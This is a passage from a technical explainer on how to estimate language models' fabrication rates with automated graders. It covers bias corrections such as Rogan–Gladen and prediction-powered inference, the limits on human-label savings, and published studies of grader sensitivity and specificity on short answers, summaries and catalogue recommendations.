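Maximum likelihood looks for the values of π, Se and Sp that make all the observed labels, human and automatic, most probable. It also gives 1.9% here. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples these three methods have the same variance, that untuned prediction-powered inference does worse, and that Rogan–Gladen does worst. With the 400 random labels of the example, the order is the same:

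| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.4% | 0% to 3.9% |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 1.5% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned; efficient influence function; maximum likelihood | 1.9% | 0.7% to 3.1% |

Symmetric intervals like these are rough when there are only 8 fabrications. Chen and colleagues calculate theirs on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%.

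In their simulations, the efficient methods gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than untuned prediction-powered inference. Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient ones when the grader had 60% sensitivity and specificity. On Chatbot Arena votes, with only 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the efficient 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points. The Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 points, which is too wide to be much use. The simulated graders were weak, at 80% or below, and the simulated rates ran from 10% to 90%, so these ratios don't apply to a good grader and a 2% rate. For that case, the table suggests a ratio of less than two to one.

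A tester with very few labels may do slightly better by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to maximum likelihood to keep the fitted sensitivity and false-positive rate from taking implausible values. The limits are 75% credible intervals computed from the labelled sample, so each rate has a 75% probability of lying within its interval, given the labels. In the example, the false-positive rate must lie between roughly 2.7% and 4.9%. The ordinary maximum-likelihood value, 3.3%, is already inside that range, and the fitted sensitivity is inside its own, so the limits change nothing. They help when an unlucky sample would otherwise put a fitted rate outside its range.

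On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe chatbot answers, Shen and colleagues found up to about 9% lower mean squared error than with the efficient methods above, equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A version that fits separate error rates at different levels of grader confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. But if the limits on sensitivity and false positives are wrong, adding data doesn't remove the bias, and ordinary maximum likelihood eventually becomes more accurate. When failures are rare, the limit on false positives matters most. At a 2% failure rate, a small mistake in it produces 49 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the limit on sensitivity. The theory covers limits fixed in advance, but the recommended procedure sets them using the same labels it then fits.

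The UK AI Security Institute's approach is a regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat every verdict, from a person or a model, as an outcome to explain. For yes-or-no flags the model could be

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁·(grader or human) + β₂·(model tested) + β₃·(grader or human × model tested)

The β₁ term measures how much more readily the grader flags outputs than people do. The β₃ term measures whether that tendency differs between the tested models, for example because a grader favours its own family. Further terms can cover answer length, individual questions or individual graders. Bayesian fitting gives a full probability distribution for each effect. A hierarchical version pools information across graders or questions of the same kind, which can narrow the intervals when each group has few labels but the groups behave alike.

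The method assumes that the regression has the right form, that the priors are reasonable and that human judgement is the right standard. β₁ can be zero even when the grader is inaccurate, because false flags and misses can cancel out, so the tester needs the question-level terms to detect such errors. Dubois and colleagues mention a conventional threshold that treats effects within 0.18 of zero on the log-odds scale as negligible. That seems too generous for rare behaviour, since a shift of 0.18 raises a 2.0% rate to 2.4%.

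All of their examples use simulated data, so they show how to find a bias but not how much the model narrows an interval on real outputs. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later account of the framework, adds that the fitted model can simulate the effect of removing a given bias, such as how often graders would agree, without rerunning the evaluation. For a single rate from a single model, tuned prediction-powered inference is simpler and requires fewer assumptions. The regression is more useful for explaining why a grader and people disagree.

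### The transfer assumption

Every correction assumes that something measured on the labelled outputs also holds for the unlabelled ones. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the whole set, which a tester can guarantee by drawing them at random. This assumption may not hold when the labels come from an older test or another model.

Lee and colleagues set out what each method needs in that case. Rogan–Gladen needs only the grader's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Prediction-powered inference also needs the average gap between grader and human labels to stay the same, and that gap depends on the true rate. Methods that count each flag as a fixed fraction of a fabrication need the grader's precision to stay the same, and precision depends even more strongly on the true rate.

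Suppose a tester calibrates on a model that fabricates 2% of the time and reuses the labels for a model that fabricates 10% of the time. The grader has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity on both models, and there are enough outputs to ignore sampling noise.

| Method | Estimate for a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|
| Raw rate | 11.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 9.0% |
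| Prediction-powered, tuned on the old labels | 4.6% |

The method with the narrowest interval on a proper random sample performs worst of the four here, and worse than no correction. It still counts 38% of flags as correct, although 77% of flags on the new model are correct. Lee and colleagues also found, in a simulation with a weaker grader, that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when the true rate differed between the calibration sample and the test.

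Rogan–Gladen can also give wrong results, because graders' error rates change too. If specificity was 97% in calibration but is 96% on the new outputs, a true rate of 2% is estimated as 3.1%. A calibration sample full of blatant inventions would overstate sensitivity, and one full of short, simple answers would probably overstate specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then averaging. This helps if length is what changes the grader's behaviour and each group has enough labels. Most testers would not have enough, since even 300 clean labels in total give an interval of 0% to 4.4%.

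### Weak graders and negative rates

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, Youden's J, so it magnifies every error in the numerator by 1/J. This factor is 1.15 at J = 0.87 and 2.3 at J = 0.44, the value for GPT-5.5 on questions about images. Fiedler estimated a J of 0.094 for Mistral Large on Gemma 3's biology answers, which magnifies errors more than tenfold. The interval for that J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, and a negative J would reverse the direction of the correction. Tuned prediction-powered inference copes better with a poor grader because λ approaches zero as J does, and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

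Corrected rates can also be negative. If the grader in the worked example had flagged 50 of the 2,000 outputs, the measured rate would be 2.5%, below the 3% false-positive rate from calibration, and the corrected rate would be −0.6%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, treats such results as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to software for the same calculation, notes that the problem arises whenever the measured rate is outside the range from 1 − Sp to Se.

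A negative estimate can occur by chance. With the calibration sample in the worked example, a model whose true rate is 0.5% would get a negative estimate about a third of the time. A negative estimate can also mean that the grader is more accurate on the test outputs than on the calibration sample. This is probably the better explanation when the estimate is far below zero or when many models have negative estimates, as they did in an audit of recommender systems covered in the next section. Reporting a negative estimate as 0% hides this possible difference in accuracy. It also biases the average of many corrected rates upward, because it raises the negative estimates without lowering the high ones.

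### Reusing one calibration sample for several models

Rogan–Gladen seems to offer a large saving, because a tester could measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to every new model. Fiedler tested this in the comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of Gemma 3's lead in accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| | Maths | Biology |
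|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw grades | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one model's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Sharing the labels made the error worse in both subjects. In biology, it increased Qwen's false lead from 13 points to 33, with an interval that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Using separate labels removed the false confidence but made the Rogan–Gladen interval useless. Tuned prediction-powered inference did best overall, though in biology it overstated Gemma 3's lead threefold and its interval also missed the true value.

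Fiedler recommends first checking whether the grader's J differs between the models. In biology it clearly did, by 0.29, with an interval well away from zero. In maths the interval included zero, so a tester might reasonably have gone ahead with sharing and would then have reported a lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that sharing is safe, particularly when the models are close. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labelling.

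Switching to another formula doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that if prediction-powered inference reuses one model's labels for another, it is unbiased only when λ equals 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

### Comparing prompt conditions

The same problem arises when a researcher tests one set of models under different prompts, for example to see if pressure from a user makes a model invent more. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about 180 cities, films and scientists that don't exist. In a follow-up message, Crayton then asked the model to reconsider, claimed certainty, or insisted that the thing existed. An automatic grader flagged unsupported claims about the invented entity, using fixed rules and a language model for ambiguous replies. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the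 study measures disagreement between automatic systems and can't show which one was right.

In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the grader had an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and its maximum is 1.) But the grader's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% of 38 clean replies under one prompt to 33.3% of 21 under another. A test across all six prompts did not rule out equal rates. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 clean replies per prompt.

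Crayton then compared prompts on the same 300 pairs of model and question. Based on the grader's labels, a message claiming certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. Based on the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the grader had overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

The rate measured by the grader rose 11.3 points, from 39.7% to 51.0%, when the message also insisted that the entity existed and demanded a direct answer. Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to each prompt, using 48 labelled replies for each. The grader missed no unsupported claims in those samples, but its specificity was 96% for the neutral prompt and 82% for the insistent one. The correction lowered the rates to 37.2% and 40.3%. The corrected increase was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points,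 so the data are also compatible with a decrease.

The cause is the small calibration sample. Specificity was estimated from only 25 clean replies for the neutral prompt and 28 for the other, and the uncertainty in both estimates carries into the difference. Labelling all 300 pairs under both prompts gave an increase of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. That took 600 labels instead of 96, but it needed no assumption about transfer. For a difference of a few points, labelling the same cases under both prompts seems a better use of effort.

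### How many human labels a grader can save

These methods are all meant to replace a large human study with a few human labels and many automatic ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels when the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. This limit holds however many outputs the grader labels.

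Dorner and colleagues first prove that, when verdicts are yes-or-no, no unbiased estimator that uses only the labels can have lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference. With unlimited grader labels, the share of human labels this method saves equals ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader's agreement with the truth does not exceed the model's score.

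For fabrication, the model's score is the share of its outputs that are clean. The condition therefore says that the grader makes mistakes at least as often as the model fabricates. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity meets it easily when fabrication is rare:

| True fabrication rate | Outputs the grader judges wrongly | Most human labels it can save |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 66% |
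| 2% | 3.1% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 11% |

The grader is equally good in every row, but it saves less human labelling as the tested model improves. At a 0.5% fabrication rate, most of its flags are false, and a tester who needed 1,000 human labels without it would still need about 890 with it. High agreement with people does not prevent this, since the grader is right 97% of the time in the last row.

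This is a problem for frontier models, the newest and most capable ones, because they are the models people most want to test. If Astra's published 4.2% were its true hallucination rate, a grader that misjudged at least 4.2% of Astra's outputs could save at most half of the human labels. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues with 2024 models, the savings were smaller than the theory allows. When GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B graded answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the possible saving was often well below half. It exceeded half only when one of the stronger graders marked Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the saving somewhat, but not beyond half for models near the frontier.

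The limit has exceptions, and some of them matter for fabrication. Checking a claim can be much easier than getting it right. A grader that opens the cited paper, or reads the log of an agent that claims to have run the tests, has evidence that the model may have lacked or ignored. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with half as many errors as the tested model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to three quarters. For a 2% fabrication rate, a grader with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would reduce it by about 90%. Real graders may not be this accurate. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found no grader accurate enough for a Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat the same number of human labels used alone, although stronger graders came closer. By their formula, a grader would need sensitivity and specificity both above about 98% when the fabrication rate is 2%.

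A tester can also get past the limit by giving up one of its conditions. The proof doesn't cover biased methods such as that of Shen and colleagues, but their gains over tuned prediction-powered inference have been modest. A tester who already knows the grader's error rates from other models could save much more labelling, since the tested model would then need no human labels. This relies entirely on the assumption that those error rates transfer to the tested model. That assumption failed in Fiedler's biology comparison, and nobody can check it for a new model without labelling some of that model's outputs.

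## Experiments that check fabrication graders against human labels

Several studies have compared graders with people on the same outputs, and they show how much a grader's error rates vary with the kind of output. The evidence is strongest for summaries and catalogue items and weakest for short factual questions, even though those questions look the easiest to grade.

### Short factual questions

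The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of questions with short answers, such as names, dates and numbers, in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no tools and is instructed to admit ignorance rather than guess. A grader compares each answer with a stored reference and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Only incorrect answers count as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is their share of all responses not marked correct.

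When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, they tried four models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with manual grading. They did not publish how often it agreed, how many answers people had graded, or in which direction it erred. By August 2026 the grader was a later Gemini model, which Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced with GPT-5.6 Luna, citing "strong agreement with human judgment" but again giving no figures. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. The index averages several tests, and the same update changed another of them, so the new grader's effect on hallucination rates could be larger or smaller.

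Jackson and colleagues also ran the test ten times on a sample of models and got almost the same scores each time, but this doesn't rule out consistent grader errors.

Artificial Analysis currently lists Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, as the most accurate model, with 79% of questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed at 8% by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions. Fable 5.2's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, the share of the 21% it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly.

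Because this denominator excludes correct answers, the rate is very sensitive to a grader that wrongly rejects them. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model answers 1,800 of them correctly, gets 48 wrong and declines 1,152. Its rate is 48 / 1,200, or 4%. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of the correct answers, it adds 18 false positives, and the rate rises to 66 / 1,218, or 5.4%.

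Some errors are built into the grading rules. In one example from Jackson and colleagues' published instructions, the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a software package and the model answers "1.5". The instructions describe this answer as "correct but incomplete" but still mark it incorrect, so it would count as a hallucination. Another example accepts 1.75 metres for a man whose height is 1.73 metres. A grader that followed both examples would produce a false positive in the first case and miss an error in the second.

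### Wrong and outdated reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, even a perfect grader will flag a correct answer. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). At least two people supplied a source for each reference answer, but some of the answers were still wrong.

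Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, produced a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. After they had removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and applied some other filters, 1,218 questions were left. They then dropped 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed, and corrected some of the other answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5, although the model hadn't changed. (The score is an F1 that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted ones. Gemini attempted nearly everything, so for this model it is close to the percentage correct.)

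That 12% is four times the error rate of about 3% that Fan and colleagues cite for SimpleQA. The 12% includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong reference answers, but the selection of questions probably also widened the gap. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. Questions with bad reference answers are overrepresented in that group, because a model that answers them correctly is still marked wrong.

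The same thing happens when a tester removes easy questions to keep a test difficult. AA-Omniscience started with 6,000 questions, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped those that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Suppose that 3% of the original references, or 180, were wrong. Nearly all of them would remain, because few models would have matched a wrong reference, and they would make up about 6% of the smaller test. A model that knew every answer would then have about 180 answers marked incorrect. Those would be its only failures, so its hallucination rate would be 100%.

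Numerical answers cause a different problem, because a tester has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. SimpleQA's original rule required a match to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced it with an acceptable range for each question, usually within 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. On the same 1,073 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4, or about 20 more answers graded correct. If the new grades are right, the old rule had marked about 3% of the model's correct answers as wrong.

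Some of the new grades are not clearly right. One model answered 8,333 when asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and the new range runs from 8,199 to 8,365, so the model's answer now passes. That is sensible if the test is meant to measure approximate knowledge, but the model apparently made up an exact figure, which is a fabrication under the definition used here. The wider range therefore removes some false positives but lets some fabrications pass.

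Reference answers also go out of date. For example, the grading instructions of Haas and colleagues include a question about how many citations a famous paper has, with an accepted range of 118,000 to 122,000. A model with more recent information would give a higher number, and the grader would mark it wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a group of Google tests, avoids this problem in its short-answer test by using only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, such as who was US president in 1995. It also requires every answer to have support in Wikipedia. Choosing facts this way keeps references from going out of date, but it doesn't correct references that were wrong from the start.

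To find weaknesses in the grader, Haas and colleagues ran it ten times on each answer with the randomness turned up, then read the answers on which its verdicts varied most. The verdicts often varied when a correct answer came with extra information, when a number was roughly right, and when an answer contained hedging or a statement that the information didn't exist. The researchers rewrote the instructions to cover these cases. Repeated grading is an easy way to find ambiguous rules, but it can't find mistakes the grader makes every time. They used GPT-4.1 as the grader and published no sensitivity or specificity for it, before or after the changes.

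### Long answers and summaries

Later graders of long answers follow the approach of two older systems. FActScore (2023) splits a biography into short facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. It reports that its automatic version estimated a model's overall score to within 2%, but false positives and misses on individual facts could have cancelled out in that score. SAFE (2024) uses web searches instead of Wikipedia. It agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and when its developers examined 100 of the disagreements, they decided that SAFE was right in 76. If those 100 were typical, the crowd workers had mislabelled about a fifth of all the facts, which makes their labels a poor standard for measuring a grader.

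More recent leaderboards for summaries and other document-based answers check their graders in different ways. For FACTS Grounding (2025), Google tested several versions of each grader's instructions on a held-out set and kept the best. This test shows which instructions work best but doesn't measure the error in the final score. Google also combines the verdicts of several graders to reduce bias. Vectara has ranked models with its own classifier, HHEM, which estimates whether a summary is consistent with its source. When Vectara released an open version in 2024, it reported the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on public sets of human-labelled text.

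Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to whether a grader will overstate or understate a rate. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five graders on 11 published datasets of summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and similar text. The people who built those datasets had already labelled whether a document supported each claim, usually a single sentence. One of the 11 contains four quite different kinds of text, so Godbole and Jia split it and reported on 14 sets. (They treat supported claims as positives, so their true positive rate is specificity here, and their true negative rate is sensitivity.)

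The two best graders were GPT-4 Turbo, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.2%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model built for this task, with 77.4%. Their scores were almost equal, but they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either grader were flagged by both. Agreement was even lower on the sets where unsupported claims were rare. Two developers checking the same model for errors could therefore find different problems if they used different graders.

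On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 53% of unsupported claims (sensitivity) and accepted 68% of supported ones (specificity). Bespoke-MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but its sensitivity and specificity were nearly the reverse. If 20% of claims were unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo would flag about 36% of all claims as unsupported, and Bespoke-MiniCheck would flag about 51%.

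The errors also went in opposite directions on real data. On summaries of media interviews from a set called TofuEval, all five graders had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. Three of them, including GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck, reported fewer unsupported claims than the human labellers did. The other two, both smaller MiniCheck models, reported more. Godbole and Jia also estimated how much room for improvement each grader would suggest was left on this task:

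| Grader | Error per claim | Error per summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 points too low | 18.3 points too low |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 11.2 points too high | 21.2 points too high |

The errors are larger for whole summaries because mistakes on single claims, both misses and false positives, add up. For one of the models that wrote the summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's rate per summary was almost 30 points too low.

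On RAGTruth, which Godbole and Jia split into four parts, the graders consistently flagged too many claims as unsupported. The size of the error also depended on which model wrote the text. On recent news, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the rate by 7.3 points for small models but 0.8 points for larger ones, which made the small models look about 6.5 points worse relative to the larger ones than they were.

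The graders did somewhat better at ranking models. On the eight sets with outputs from at least six models, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of models and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%. A pair counted as misjudged if the grader's results showed a significant difference and the human labels did not, or vice versa. None of the graders reversed a significant difference, unlike the graders in Fiedler's biology comparison. But most of the models performed similarly and had few labelled outputs each, so there weren't many significant differences to reverse.

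Godbole and Jia found that shared wording is one of two causes of error that matter for testing newer models. In summaries and long answers, the graders caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused many of the document's phrases. They were also more likely to flag supported claims that paraphrased heavily. A model that copies sentences from a document and changes one detail could therefore score better than a model that paraphrases the document accurately.

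The other cause is splitting up long documents. Some graders can process only a few hundred words at once, so they check a claim against each section separately. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on 500-token sections (roughly 400 words) and compared its verdicts with those it gave on the full document. When a claim drew on wording from more than one section, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 sets. The opposite change always occurred less than 5% of the time. Splitting documents therefore adds false positives, mostly for claims that combine information from different places.

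Godbole and Jia also used RAGTruth to test corrections. They took human labels for one model, used them to correct Bespoke-MiniCheck's rates for the five others, and repeated this with each model in turn. One method was the Rogan–Gladen correction, under the name "adjusted counts". Another was to move the cut-off score at which a claim gets a flag until the measured rate matched the human rate for the labelled model. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

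| Text | No correction | Rogan–Gladen | Moved cut-off | Rogan–Gladen, labels from the model with the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 65.6 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 11.2 |
| Answers from web passages | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 22.9 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 52.8 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction made the estimates worse on three of the four kinds of text. It did especially badly when the labelled text came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the lowest rate of unsupported claims, because there were too few of them to estimate the grader's sensitivity. Moving the cut-off worked best, but it makes false positives and misses cancel at one model's true rate, so it should do less well for a model with a very different rate. Even here, its largest error on business descriptions was 13 points. The common practice of choosing the cut-off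 with the best balanced accuracy increased the average error on all four kinds of text.

These results directly concern fabrication, meaning unsupported content. The graders date from 2024 or earlier. Godbole and Jia assume the human labels are right, though they acknowledge that some may be wrong or ambiguous.

### Invented catalogue items

The measured fabrication rate depends heavily on the grader, even for a question that seems to have a definite answer, such as whether a film or toy is in a catalogue. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend ten items each to about 300 users. The items were meant to come from one of three catalogues: MovieLens (films), Yelp (local businesses) or Amazon (toys and games). A recommendation counted as fabricated if the catalogue didn't contain it.

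The usual way to check whether an item named by a model exists is to compare its title with catalogue titles using a text-matching rule. Requiring an exact match wrongly flagged about half of the real items as fabricated, because models write titles in slightly different forms. A popular looser rule accepts a match when one title contains all the words of the other, so a short catalogue entry, such as a toy's generic name, matches many longer invented names. On a labelled sample of Amazon items, this rule gave a fabrication rate of about 6%, while a human labeller found 51%.

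Ravikumar instead used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. It received each recommended title with eight similar catalogue entries and had to pick the one, if any, that was the same item. Ravikumar, the only annotator, labelled 201 recommendations using the same candidate lists. The paper treats real items as positives, so its 8 "false positives" are fabrications that the grader missed, and its 16 "false negatives" are real items that it wrongly flagged as fabricated.

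The published error rates and sample shares are detailed enough to work out where the mistakes were:

| | MovieLens | Yelp | Amazon | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled items | 43 | 80 | 78 | 201 |
| Fabricated, according to the annotator | 3 | 28 | 41 | 72 |
| Real items wrongly flagged | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Fabrications missed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| Specificity | 98% | 88% | 76% | 88% |
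| Rate from human labels | 7.0% | 35.0% | 52.6% | 35.8% |
| Rate from the grader | 9.3% | 42.5% | 53.8% | 39.8% |

The grader made 24 mistakes, 16 false positives and 8 misses. These partly cancelled, so it overstated the overall rate by only 4 points. It was least accurate on Amazon, where it misjudged 22% of the items, but the rate there was only 1.3 points too high because the 9 false positives and 8 misses nearly cancelled. On Yelp it misjudged only 7.5% of the items, but every mistake was a false positive, so the rate was 7.5 points too high.

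Ravikumar chose this grader because its total was close to the human one, and argues that F1, the usual measure, can't identify the best tool for estimating a rate. The loose matching rule had an F1 of 0.86, compared with the grader's 0.90, and a rule that called every item real scored 0.78. This is a sound argument for judging a grader by its effect on the rate, but the grader's mistakes cancel out only near one true rate. If its Amazon error rates held for a model that invented only 10% of its toys, the grader would report about 30%.

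The models' uncorrected fabrication rates were 0.6% to 2.7% on MovieLens, 11.6% to 38.7% on Yelp and 49.3% to 61.0% on Amazon. The Rogan–Gladen correction widened the Amazon range to 44.4% to 65.4% and pushed three of the four MovieLens rates below zero. Ravikumar attributes the negative rates to the labelled sample containing only three fabricated films, but the single false positive seems to matter more. One wrong flag among 40 real films gives an estimated false-positive rate of 2.5%, and three of the models had uncorrected MovieLens rates below that. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0.4% to 13%, so the sample was far too small to correct rates this low.

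Ravikumar's sampling probably made the problem worse. Ravikumar chose which items to label partly by an earlier verdict on each one, and 36% of the sample was fabricated, compared with about 21% of the recommendations it came from. Oversampling flagged items also oversamples false positives, which makes the grader's specificity look lower than it is. Llama 3.3's measured fabrication rate on MovieLens was only 0.6%, so the grader's false-positive rate on that model's films could hardly have been as high as 2.5%.

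The grader handled items in batches of ten and sometimes left one out, and the software recorded each missing verdict as a fabrication. In a check, this happened to about 1% of items, which would be roughly 190 of the 18,833 in the study. These errors hardly affect the Amazon result, but they could account for a noticeable part of a 2% fabrication rate on MovieLens. An earlier round of labelling had a more serious fault, because the annotator saw only the catalogue entries that the matching rule under test had found, and so missed any real item that the rule missed. This made the rule appear never to reject a real item, and Ravikumar discarded those labels.

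The final labels aren't fully independent of the grader either, because the form showed its verdict. Ravikumar relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden and gave 95% of them the same label. But some of the candidate entries had also changed, so the check can't rule out that seeing the verdict influenced the original labels.

### Simple, elaborate and combined graders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, compared five grader designs using five language models and four sets of open-ended answers that experts had scored. The simplest design, which gave the grader one complete set of scoring criteria (a rubric), reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale, more than any other design. Splitting up the criteria and judging each one separately did consistently worse. Having software rewrite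 the grader's instructions often added noise or tuned the instructions too closely to artificial examples.

In several cases the single-rubric grader was at least as accurate as non-expert labellers, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This supports using graders instead of non-expert labellers, but it also means that agreement with those labellers is weak evidence of a grader's accuracy on specialist subjects.

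The RAND study concerns general grading. It measures how far a score was from the expert's score, regardless of direction, so it doesn't show whether the graders were too strict or too lenient. Dev and colleagues split the marking criteria, whereas a fabrication grader splits the text to look for evidence on each statement, so the study also doesn't show that testers should stop splitting long answers into claims.

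A study from the National University of Singapore does separate the two kinds of error, and its graders were much too lenient. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all fourteen. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. The paper, *Beyond Consensus* (2025), credits a separate team at the university with helping to annotate the output of two of them. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the research centre's summary of the project, the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. (AICET counts valid feedback as the positive case, so these figures are specificity and sensitivity here.)

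A grader that accepted exactly 96% of valid feedback and caught exactly 25% of invalid feedback would overstate rates of invalid feedback below about 5% and understate higher ones. The measured rate would be 4.4% if the true rate were 2%, and 8.2% if the true rate were 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback, the lowest share of any model. Its Youden's J is higher than the first grader's (0.37 against 0.21), but its measured rate would be 17% if the true rate were 2%.

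Combining graders helped little until the researchers lowered the number of votes needed to flag feedback. The largest error in any model's estimated rate was 17.6 points without combining graders and 14.8 with a majority vote of all fourteen. The majority vote made little difference because most of the graders missed the same faults, and nearly 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. When the researchers instead flagged any feedback that at least four graders rejected, the largest error fell to 2.8 points. This lower threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity. The best threshold depends on how common faults are, so four votes may be a poor choice for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

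The researchers also fitted a regression that estimated each grader's two error rates from human labels. With labels for five models, which took about 200 hours to produce, the largest error fell to 1.2 points. However, people had labelled only six models, so calibrating on five leaves only one to test at a time. All six gave feedback on the same programs, so the study doesn't test whether the error rates apply to other tasks. The grading also only partly concerns fabrication, because the feedback contained ordinary mistakes in reasoning about code as well as hallucinated bugs.

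Artificial Analysis combines two graders to the opposite effect in its test of legal work. The first lists possible hallucinations and quotes the evidence for each. The second checks the source documents and upholds, dismisses or merges each item. This should reduce false positives, because the second grader can dismiss the first one's errors, but it can't add fabrications that the first one missed. For example, if the first grader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the second upholds 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 80% of the false ones, together they have 81% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the true fabrication rate is 2%, adding the second grader lowers the measured rate from 11.6% to 3.6%.

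The Singapore rule and this one are each reasonable for their purpose. Acting on a few objections helps when a tester expects many faults and lenient graders, while requiring confirmation helps when the tester expects few faults. Artificial Analysis compared several checkers before choosing this one and found GPT-6 Sol effective at finding material hallucinations. The company has not given the combined system's sensitivity and specificity.

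### Newer models and other subjects

The graders with known sensitivity and specificity can be compared by calculating what each would report for the same true rate:

| Grader | Output | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported if the true rate is 2% | Reported if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (Godbole and Jia) | Expert answers | 53% | 68% | 32% | 36% |
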